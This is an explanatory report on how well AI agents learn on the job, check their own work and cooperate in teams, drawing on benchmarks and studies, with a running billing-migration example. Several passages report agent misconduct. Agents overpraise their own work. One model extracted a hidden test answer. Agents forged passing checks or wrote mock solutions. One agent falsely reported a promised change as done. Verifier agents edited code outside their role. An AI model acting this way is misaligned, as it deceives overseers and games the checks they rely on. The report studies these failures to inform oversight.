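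One way to reduce the loss of old skills during new training is to mix old examples with the new ones. A large language model has an enormous range of skills, so developers have to choose which ones the old examples will cover, then test whether any skills have got worse. Another way is to leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which limits the loss but also limits how much the model can change.

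A single project also provides few examples to learn from. From one discovery about the January discount, a model could learn that billing projects always involve a 10% discount, that clerks are worth listening to, or that account prefixes matter. The second lesson is the most useful, but the example is consistent with all three. People face the same ambiguity, but they have years of experience working in offices and can ask colleagues what they meant.

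Finally, it is often unclear which actions training should reinforce. The finance director signs the acceptance form in June, after thousands of actions, and nobody can tell from the signature which of them helped. If the missing discount went unnoticed, training would reinforce that mistake along with everything else. A wrong lesson in the weights is much harder to find than a wrong note, which somebody can read and delete.

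Some progress is possible on narrower problems, such as remembering that a customer prefers short invoices, which is much easier than getting better at moving billing systems. *RPMem* (2026) stores what a model learns about a user across sessions in trained parameters. On a test of user preferences, it beat ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on new examples, by 25 percentage points. As more history accumulated between a preference and the question about it, RPMem's accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, while that of another memory system, LightMem, fell from 81% to 74%.

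### New contractors and old hands

How much agents lose by not learning on the job depends partly on which people they are compared with. For its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR gave outside contractors some issues from its own code repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

Agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so METR's horizons reflect the pace of a new hire. If the same ratio held for every task, work at a 12-hour horizon would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. Naam's suggestion that experts may be ten times faster than METR's baseline is consistent with this range.

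The comparison involved only a few issues in one repository. The maintainers may also have been better programmers, or may have chosen quicker solutions because they knew what their colleagues would accept. Still, a gap of 5 to 18 times is hard to explain unless familiarity played a large part.

A company that would otherwise hire a contractor for a week loses little if the agent starts as a newcomer, because the contractor would too. But a contractor who stays for six months will come to work more like a maintainer. An agent with fixed weights has to rely on its notes to improve in the same way, and METR's comparison did not test whether good notes would be enough.

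### What firms remember, and what they forget

It would be wrong to assume that companies keep what they learn indefinitely. Linda Argote, who studies organisations at Carnegie Mellon University, has measured how quickly they lose it. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, examined American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They treated a yard's experience as a stock that production adds to and time wears away:

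K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t) is the month's output, and λ is the share of earlier experience that remains from one month to the next. The estimate of λ was about 0.75, so a yard that stopped building would have only about 3% of its experience left after a year.

Later work suggests that this is too pessimistic. Peter Thompson reanalysed the Liberty ships in 2007 with better data and found much slower forgetting. In a 2000 study, Lanier Benkard estimated that about 61% of what Lockheed had learned from building its TriStar airliner survived a year. Researchers infer this knowledge from how much labour each ship or aircraft required, so a change in the product or the workforce can look like forgetting. But the studies all found that firms lose some of their knowledge when production slows.

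Staff turnover is an obvious cause of lost knowledge, but not the only one. It did not explain the loss in Argote, Beckman and Epple's shipyard data. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found that pizza shops, where employees come and go quickly, lost about half of their accumulated knowledge within a month.

Firms retain more when they build knowledge into routines. One pizza shop found that arranging pepperoni like the spokes of a wheel before baking a deep-dish pizza leaves it evenly spread. Other shops adopted the method, and new employees could follow it without knowing who invented it. A saved skill does much the same for an agent, except that thousands of copies can use it at once, while each new cook has to learn the pattern.

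Teams also remember who knows what. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) trained people to assemble radios, then had them do it in small groups. Groups that had trained together made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately, partly because they knew whom to trust with each part of the job. Records alone do not provide this knowledge. The contract archive in the billing project listed the discount, but nobody thought to look there until the clerk mentioned it.

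## Can agents check their own work, or must someone else do it?

The accountant who checked the totals in the billing project had not worked on the conversion. This took longer than asking the conversion team, who already knew the data, but someone who misread the price rules while writing the conversion would probably misread them again while checking it.

Firms make this separation routine. In code review, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the shared code. An auditor checks a sample of a company's accounts against contracts and bank statements. Under separation of duties, the employee who adds a supplier to the payment system cannot also approve payments to that supplier, so stealing money through a fake supplier takes two people.

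A check is independent if whatever led the worker into a mistake does not also hide the mistake from the checker. Using a different person or model does not guarantee this. An accountant who compared the new invoices with the team's own price list would have approved them without the January discount. For an agent converting the billing data, the possible checks differ in how much they share with the work:

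| Who or what checks the conversion | What it shares with the work |
|---|---|
| The agent, in the same run | The model, the brief and everything in the context window |
| A new copy of the same model | The model and the brief |
| Another company's model | The brief, and probably much of the training text |
| An accountant with the same price list | The price list |
| A program that compares new invoices with old ones | Very little, because the old invoices already include the discount |

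### How much a second check adds

Suppose the converted data contain 1,000 faults, and an accountant and an auditor each miss 30% of them. The share that gets past both is

missed by both = (share the accountant misses) × (share of those that the auditor also misses)

If the two checks are independent, the auditor misses 30% of the 300 faults that the accountant missed, which leaves 90 of the 1,000 faults, or 9%. If the auditor instead misses 80% of those 300 faults, 240 remain, or 24%. The auditor's overall miss rate would still be 30% if they missed only 60 of the 700 faults that the accountant caught. Measuring each checker's accuracy separately would therefore not distinguish these cases, although the auditor finds 210 additional faults in the first and only 60 in the second.

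A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its mistakes are independent. If an accountant misses 30% of faults, an auditor who independently misses half of all faults leaves 15% undetected. A checker who shares the accountant's blind spots, and so misses 80% of what the accountant missed, leaves 24%. If each additional checker of this kind misses 80% of what all the earlier ones missed, it takes four of them to do better than the single independent auditor.

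### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

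Shared mistakes are a likely reason for much of the vote's shortfall against the best model. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. Weaker models outvoting the best one may also have contributed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or share characteristics such as developer or design. Even two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Upgrading both the worker and the checker could therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that the checker misses.

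An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 exam questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. However, when nearly every model agrees on an answer marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong.

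All three comparisons measure how models answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models check work. A checker can open files and run programs, and recognising a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. But a check by a different model, like voting, does not help when the mistake comes from missing information.

### A helpful critic and a generous judge

Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it, even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem is worst in tasks such as design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. Anthropic's harness for building applications therefore uses separate agents to plan, build and evaluate, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026). Anthropic says separating the builder from the evaluator helps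 a lot but does not remove the leniency by itself, because the evaluator is still a language model.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported the same optimism on the Remote Labor Index, its test of freelance projects. The Center added a critic agent that opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief. The agent doing the project then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved the results but gives no figure for the gain, so it is unclear how much came from the criticism and how much from the extra work the loop allowed.

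The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an agent. It adjusted the automated judge's acceptance threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human one, then applied it to two newer models:

| Model that did the work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
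| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

On 240 projects, the judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong by the human standard. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which makes it useful for comparing them, but it would be much less useful to a client deciding whether to pay a freelancer.

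The Center's explanation is that checking this work takes the same skills as doing it. To judge a 3D model, an agent has to open it in the right program, use that program and look at the result as a client would, all of which current agents do poorly. For example, an agent would have to open the 3D model behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture to notice that the picture is misleading.

The critic may also have contributed to the overestimate, although the Center did not test this. The newer models' work had already been through rounds of automated criticism, which would remove the faults a model can detect and leave the rest. An automated judge that tends to miss the same kinds of faults would then find few in the finished work. If so, a critic can improve the work while making a later automated check less informative.

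### Finding the mistake in a long run

A checker can also read the record of a run rather than the finished work. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake that human annotators had marked in each faulty run. The best score was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 7.2% of the first mistakes in software runs. The models often came close. GPT-5.5's software score rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the marked mistake counted as correct. The best score on biological data analysis, where runs averaged only ten steps, was 63.2%.

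Deciding whether a run contains any mistake at all should be easier. Rahman and colleagues report how many faulty runs each judge caught and how many of its alarms were right. Together with the number of runs of each kind, these figures show how often the judges also raised false alarms:

| Judge | Kind of run | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 82% | 55% |
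| GPT-5.5 | Terminal | 98% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 92% | About 50% |

A company that used GPT-5.5 to judge its software runs would have to recheck more than half of the sound ones, while a company that used Claude Opus 4.6 would miss two thirds of the faulty ones. The usual combined score, F1, makes the judges look better, with a best result of 69.9% on software and 88.2% on terminal tasks. But so many of the runs were faulty that flagging every run without reading it would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%.

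These judges worked only from the record of each run. A checker that can rerun the code or inspect the resulting files might do much better.

Training can also improve a checker. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, so a checker that approves every step can look accurate without catching any errors. To prevent this, they rewarded the step labels by multiplying the share of correct steps recognised by the share of wrong steps caught. A checker that approves every step in a faulty run therefore gets no reward for its step labels, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it half the maximum.

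Scout then chose the most promising of several attempts at each task:

| Test | Attempts per task | Success with one attempt | Success when Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | About 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench when it did the choosing, so training mattered. But Scout's gain there is seven or eight tasks out of 89. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, and it may have practised on some of the same tasks. Its 3.1-point gain on BixBench, which was not part of its training, is probably a better guide to how it would do on new kinds of work. The paper is a preprint that still contains placeholders for some of its analyses.

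Choosing among attempts also requires at least one good attempt. When METR ran the same task repeatedly, the runs mostly all succeeded or all failed, so a checker would rarely have both good and bad attempts to choose between.

### What a program can check

With formal proof, the checker doesn't need as much skill as the author. The author writes a claim and its proof in a language with exact rules, and a fairly small program confirms that every step follows from the ones before. Checking a proof can take seconds, even though finding it may take months of expert work. A confident tone or attractive presentation doesn't affect the result. An agent can submit a thousand bad proofs at little risk, because the program will reject them all.

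A proof about software can cover every possible input. For example, it could establish that the conversion preserves the total balance for any customer table, including tables that the company has never seen. An ordinary test covers only the cases that somebody chose, though a good choice can reveal problems that nobody expected. The 900 discounted accounts are 2.25% of the 40,000 customers, so a random sample of 100 accounts has a good chance of including at least one:

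chance of including a discounted account = 1 − (1 − 0.0225)^100 ≈ 90%

If the test compares the sampled accounts' new January invoices with their old ones, it will probably expose the missing discount, even though the test's author doesn't know the discount exists. But if the agent writes the expected results from the same price list it used for the conversion, every test will pass, however many there are. A formal proof could also show that all 40,000 invoices follow the price list exactly when 900 of them are wrong.

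Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change instead of any correct solution. Agents can also cheat on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted a hidden answer in one of METR's tests. Rahman and colleagues found runs in which agents wrote mock solutions or forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks that had no automatic check to expose the fake.

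### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Even when an agent passes automated tests without cheating, the tests leave much of its work unchecked. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches were for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and uses automated tests to score solutions. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

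METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scored models relative to that rate. A model with 34% of its patches accepted, for example, would score 50%. On this scale, the models' maintainer acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

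Maintainers rejected some patches only because of style or the project's conventions. In other cases, they found that the patch broke other code or did not properly fix the problem, so the tests had missed faults in how the code worked as well as how it was written.

METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human patches, which shows how much their decisions vary.

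Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested newer models on 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote down what they would require before accepting a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that breaks an essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

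One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning has several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sends the first line through the function and prints the rest directly. The output is currently the same as if every line went through the function, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there.

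FrontierCode also checks the tests that agents write by running them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after the repair does not show that the repair worked.

These scores are not acceptance rates and cannot be compared directly with METR's. Cognition sells a coding agent, and it deliberately chose hard tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so the June scores don't show how well the best current models perform.

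### When people cannot keep up

What programs and models cannot check falls to people, and agents now produce work faster than people can review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technical chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company's total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Its reviews changed accordingly:

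| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no other person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Quality did not visibly drop. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may not have been catching much, since about half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment both before and after. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Code review also spreads knowledge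 of the code among colleagues, and a count of reversed changes would not show whether that knowledge was lost.

The company is also a single case, and it has many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. Other evidence is mixed on how much extra work AI-written code makes for reviewers. He and colleagues found that AI-written code took about 20% longer to get from a first human review to acceptance, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

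*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects for AI research and development, where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

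Contributors who run fleets of agents delegated the most to them and had the smallest share of their work reviewed, with the rate falling below 30%. Projects reviewed only about half of these contributors' work in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors predates AI.

He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. In the billing project, a program could compare all the converted dates, so the accountant could focus on price exceptions and anything that would be hard to undo once it reached a customer.

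## When does dividing the work among many agents help?

The billing project needed a tax specialist and a database engineer because the project lead could do neither job. Firms often divide work for this reason. Tax law takes years to learn, and somebody who works on it every day gets faster and makes fewer mistakes. An agent called an orchestrator can divide a project in much the same way, by splitting the task, handing the parts to other agents and combining their results. But agents differ from employees, so only some of a firm's reasons for dividing work apply to them.

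### What firms gain and what they pay

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people specialise. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs often limit it more. Narrower jobs make each worker more productive, but more people's work then has to fit together. A firm should stop splitting jobs when the next split would add more in coordination costs than it gains in productivity.

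Luis Garicano, another economist, used a similar trade-off in 2000 to explain hierarchies. Most problems at work are routine, so it would be wasteful to teach everyone to solve the rare ones. Junior workers solve what they can and pass the rest up to a few experts. A clerk on the billing project can correct a misspelled address but sends a question about tax on a cancelled contract to the specialist.

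Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the drawbacks of a large team in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). New people need training, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five workers and 1,225 for fifty. Brooks's best-known conclusion is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

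Some work also has to happen in a fixed order. If that applies to a share s of the job, n workers can speed it up by at most

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that must happen in order limits how much extra agents can speed up a project. Suppose that 30% of a billing migration must happen in order, because nobody can convert prices until the price rules are set. Sixteen agents would then finish about 2.9 times as fast as one, and even an unlimited number would finish only about 3.3 times as fast.

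The formula leaves out communication. If every pair of workers delays the project by 0.1% of the time that one worker would need for the whole job, a large team ends up slower than a single worker:

| Workers | Pairs | Speed-up without communication costs | Speed-up with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 36 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 120 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 3.2 | 0.65 |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and real teams avoid most of these conversations. If everyone on a team of fifty reports to one lead, the team needs only 49 channels, but the lead must keep up with 49 people.

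### When every worker is the same model

Copies of one model all have the same knowledge. Telling one copy that it is a tax specialist may direct its attention to tax but doesn't teach it any tax law, so the gain that Becker and Murphy describe mostly disappears. The copies also share blind spots, which makes them poor checkers of each other's work.

Agents can still work at the same time, and each has its own context window. If one agent reads 300 customer contracts, they take up much of its window. If ten agents read 30 contracts each and report only the unusual clauses, the orchestrator keeps room for the rest of the project. But each report is a summary, so it can lose details, as compaction can. The training time Brooks described also remains in a different form. A company can start a new copy of an agent in seconds, but the copy has no information about the project until it reads the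 notes.

Garicano's argument still applies to cost, since a cheap model can do routine work and leave the hard parts to an expensive one. But the stronger model may not belong in charge. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams did better on a web research test when a weak model orchestrated strong ones than when a strong model orchestrated weak ones. This held for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

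Mixing models from different companies may also save money. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided each task among three agents with separate permissions. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files, an executor does the work from a short brief, and a verifier decides whether to accept the result. A team with a Google planner and Anthropic models in the other two roles solved 26.7% of the tasks for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team solved 22.7% for $39.58. The saving is more convincing than the improvement, because the four-point difference amounts to about three runs out of 75 and the ranking of teams changed a lot between repetitions.

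### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six tests. They used nine models, the newest of which were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Other teams had an orchestrator, debated until they agreed, or combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. Average success rates varied widely:

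| Test | Kind of work | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

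Using a team had almost no effect on average, but it helped a lot in financial analysis and hurt a lot in crafting. Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. For a merger, one agent could look at news about regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings.

Crafting a wall takes three short steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. Teams of agents split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the stock and crafting. Every agent could already see the stock, and finding the recipe took one search, so the effort they spent on messages was wasted.

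The billing project contains both kinds of work. Several agents could convert separate batches of customer records, but finding out why 900 invoices are wrong takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most reliable finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. The result that passed their strictest statistical check was the link between a single agent's score and the scores of all the arrangements, which mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The interaction that would show a threshold did not pass that check. Six tests are also too few to separate the effect of a task's difficulty from that of its structure. The office tasks gained slightly from debate despite lying above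 the threshold, and the command-line tasks hardly gained at all despite lying below it. Each figure for the two coding tests comes from only 20 tasks per model.

The paper's error amplification figures need even more caution. They are 17.2 times for agents that work separately and 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures use the tokens in execution records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often the agents fail. Agents working separately failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents.

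### Two programmers in the same code

In these tests, a team works on one shared task. Programmers in a company usually have separate tasks that touch the same code, and *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents in that situation. Each agent gets its own copy of a real software project and one feature to add. The two features are compatible but require changes to overlapping or related code. The agents can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

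Across 652 such tasks, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate by a statistically significant amount. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their parts should use. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's first message contained a plan and in 51.5% when it did not, though agents that plan well may also be better at the rest of the task.

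Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why cooperation broke down. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code did not contain it. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate properly, for example by leaving questions unanswered.

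On 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. We would expect some of this drop if each additional agent also brings another feature that has to work. If each feature independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would work in 69% of cases with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The observed decline is steeper than this explanation predicts.

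Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, but they did not give people the same tasks. Two programmers who could not see each other's code would probably struggle too. Programmers in a company could open a colleague's unfinished branch, whereas each agent had to trust what its partner told it.

Later results on the same benchmark look better. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. On the other 469, pairs of agents using their system, also called Relic, succeeded 79.1% of the time. The researchers could compare the arrangements with the same model on only 47 tasks. On these, ordinary pairs still did worse than a single agent. Pairs using Relic solved 28 and the single agent solved 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

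Newer models' performance may also drop less as a team grows. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests planning by agents that act in a physical setting. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Agents did better when one policy had access to the whole team's state before acting, and letting separate agents communicate provided only part of that benefit.

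### The team or the extra computation?

Teams of agents usually use more tokens than single agents, so a fair comparison would give the single agent as many tokens as the team and let it work longer or make several attempts.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question among several others, which search in parallel and report back. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the system beat a single agent by about 90% on the company's internal research tests, and that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It also found that the number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance on a web research test. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens. Separate context windows could still be useful, because one agent cannot fit that much material in its context window.

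Kim and colleagues say that they gave every arrangement the same number of tokens, but other figures in their paper contradict this. Single agents and teams with an orchestrator had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), yet single agents had about three times as many successes per token. With equal budgets, success per token would have been nearly equal too. So extra computation may explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis. But it is a poor explanation for why teams did worse at crafting, or for the results on CooperBench, where each member of a pair could take as many actions as a single agent.

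Du and colleagues recorded the tokens in each of 360 runs, in which three models worked on ten software projects. They grouped the requirements of each project and counted how many groups the finished software met in full:

| Arrangement | Tokens per run | Groups of requirements fully met |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.4 million | 8.2% |
| Ordinary team of eight | 45.2 million | 16.0% |
| Team with software that selects each member's next action | 4.3 million | 14.1% |
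| The same team with rules it has learned (Relic) | 7.3 million | 19.8% |

The ordinary team used 13 times as many tokens as the single agent and met about twice as many groups of requirements. The better organised team in the third row achieved most of that gain with 26% more tokens than the single agent, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But that team also used a fixed scoring formula to choose its next action, based on progress, roles and available evidence. The comparison does not show how a single agent would do with similar guidance, or with a budget of 45 million tokens. The uncertainty ranges for the single agent and the better organised team also overlap, and Du and colleagues were testing their own system.

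With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the three-agent teams in *TeamBench* scored an average of 0.5 points more than a single agent over 155 tasks, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The teams scored 15.7 points higher on the 20% of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest, but 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where it had scored highest.

Part of that pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. An agent's next attempt tends to go better after a failure caused partly by bad luck, and worse after a lucky success. Sorting tasks by the single agent's score and then comparing the team with that same score therefore exaggerates both the gain on hard tasks and the loss on easy ones. Luck is less likely to explain the largest differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 20 points on 90 tasks when it worked as a team, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 improved by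 only two. *TeamBench* also gave single agents more reasoning or a second pass on a smaller set of tasks, and neither version matched the team. This is some evidence that dividing the work itself helps, at least where one agent struggles.

Counting tokens per agent can make large teams look cheaper than they are. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, which they call the optimum, but the total, which the client pays for, kept rising as the team grew. This part of their study did not measure quality, so it cannot show that eight agents do better work than one.

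They also tested a team modelled on Brooks's surgical team, in which specialists support one person in charge. It produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as other agent teams, but took longer. Most of the studies here measure success and report little about finishing times, although finishing sooner is a main reason to divide work. A company whose licence for its old billing system runs out in April might pay more for ten agents if they could finish the replacement in March.

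### What firms use to hold a team together

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues made an early attempt to explain why agent teams fail. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups: poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Wang and colleagues looked for where the errors began in their 95 failed team runs and traced only 8% of the failures to coordination. In 42%, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it invented a fact or result. A team can therefore fail for the same reasons as a single agent. In most of these runs, though, the agents were answering questions and did not have to combine changes to shared work, so coordination may matter more in a large project.

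Firms reduce conflicts by giving each piece of work an owner. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Before work starts, a planner assigns separate areas of the code to agents that run at the same time. It also orders the merges so that an agent changing something shared finishes before the agents that rely on it. In the billing project, the agent that redesigns the customer table would merge before the agent that writes the invoice program. The schedule works only if the planner divides the code correctly and the agents stay within their areas.

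Instructions alone do not keep agents in their roles. In *TeamBench*, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only instructions separated the roles, and 72 times when the operating system controlled access. The teams solved about the same share of tasks either way, so enforcing the roles did not improve the result by itself.

Work also suffers when it passes from one agent to another. In *TeamBench*, the planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and their results. This gap overstates the loss, because an executor can follow a rule without repeating its words. In ten of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent garbled or replaced the task when handing it over, so its team never saw the real question. In six of those ten, the agents also failed to ask for clarification.

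A shared record could limit this damage by letting every agent see the same requirements. In *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a planner, an actor and a verifier share a record of requirements, evidence of progress, and useful values such as file names. Nothing counts as done until the verifier has confirmed it. On a test of desktop tasks, this system raised the success rate of a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 31.6% to 62.2%, and that of the stronger MiniMax-M3 from 75.2% to 78.9%. Most of Qwen's gain may come from having a good harness of any kind, since it reached 60.2% with another harness, Agent S3.

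Firms also have someone who can settle a disagreement. The project lead, for example, could take a dispute about discounts to the finance director. In one CooperBench run, two agents had no manager to ask. One asked the other which of two approaches it preferred but got no reply, and both continued with assumptions that might not have matched.

A manager is not enough when agents fail to do what they said they would. Relic lets team members propose a rule after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared part of the code. Once the team adopts the rule, the software can assign the reviewer and block a change that lacks the required evidence. The rule also applies to agents that join later and have no information about the original problem.

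Du and colleagues tested this by giving new teams rules from earlier projects. Teams without these rules met 25.4% of the requirements tested. That rose to 34.6% when teams received the rules as text, and to 41.2% when the software also enforced them. Firms, too, often build rules such as separation of duties into their payment systems rather than rely on promises alone.

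## Do agents know what to aim for and when to ask?

The finance director in the billing example asked only to be off the old system by April, and the project lead spent three weeks finding out what that meant. A longer brief would have helped, but it could not have included the January discount, because the director didn't know about it. Other requirements, such as not billing customers twice for the same month, go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention.

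So whoever does the work has to infer what the client would accept, and decide whether to meet the deadline or get the invoices right when they can't do both. They also have to abandon approaches that aren't working, leave alone what nobody asked them to change, and recognise when guessing wrong would be worse than asking.

Suppose the director writes to an agent in March, "Please deal with the unpaid invoices before we switch." The old system holds 1,200 of them, worth $60,000 in total. At least three readings are reasonable:

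| Reading | What the agent does | What it costs if the director meant something else |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the money | Sends a reminder for every invoice | Customers who dispute a charge, or have agreed to pay in instalments, receive a demand that the company can't unsend |
| Write off the debts | Cancels the invoices and tells the customers | The company may lose up to $60,000 |
| Keep the debts open | Copies the invoices to the new system | A clerk spends a day removing them |

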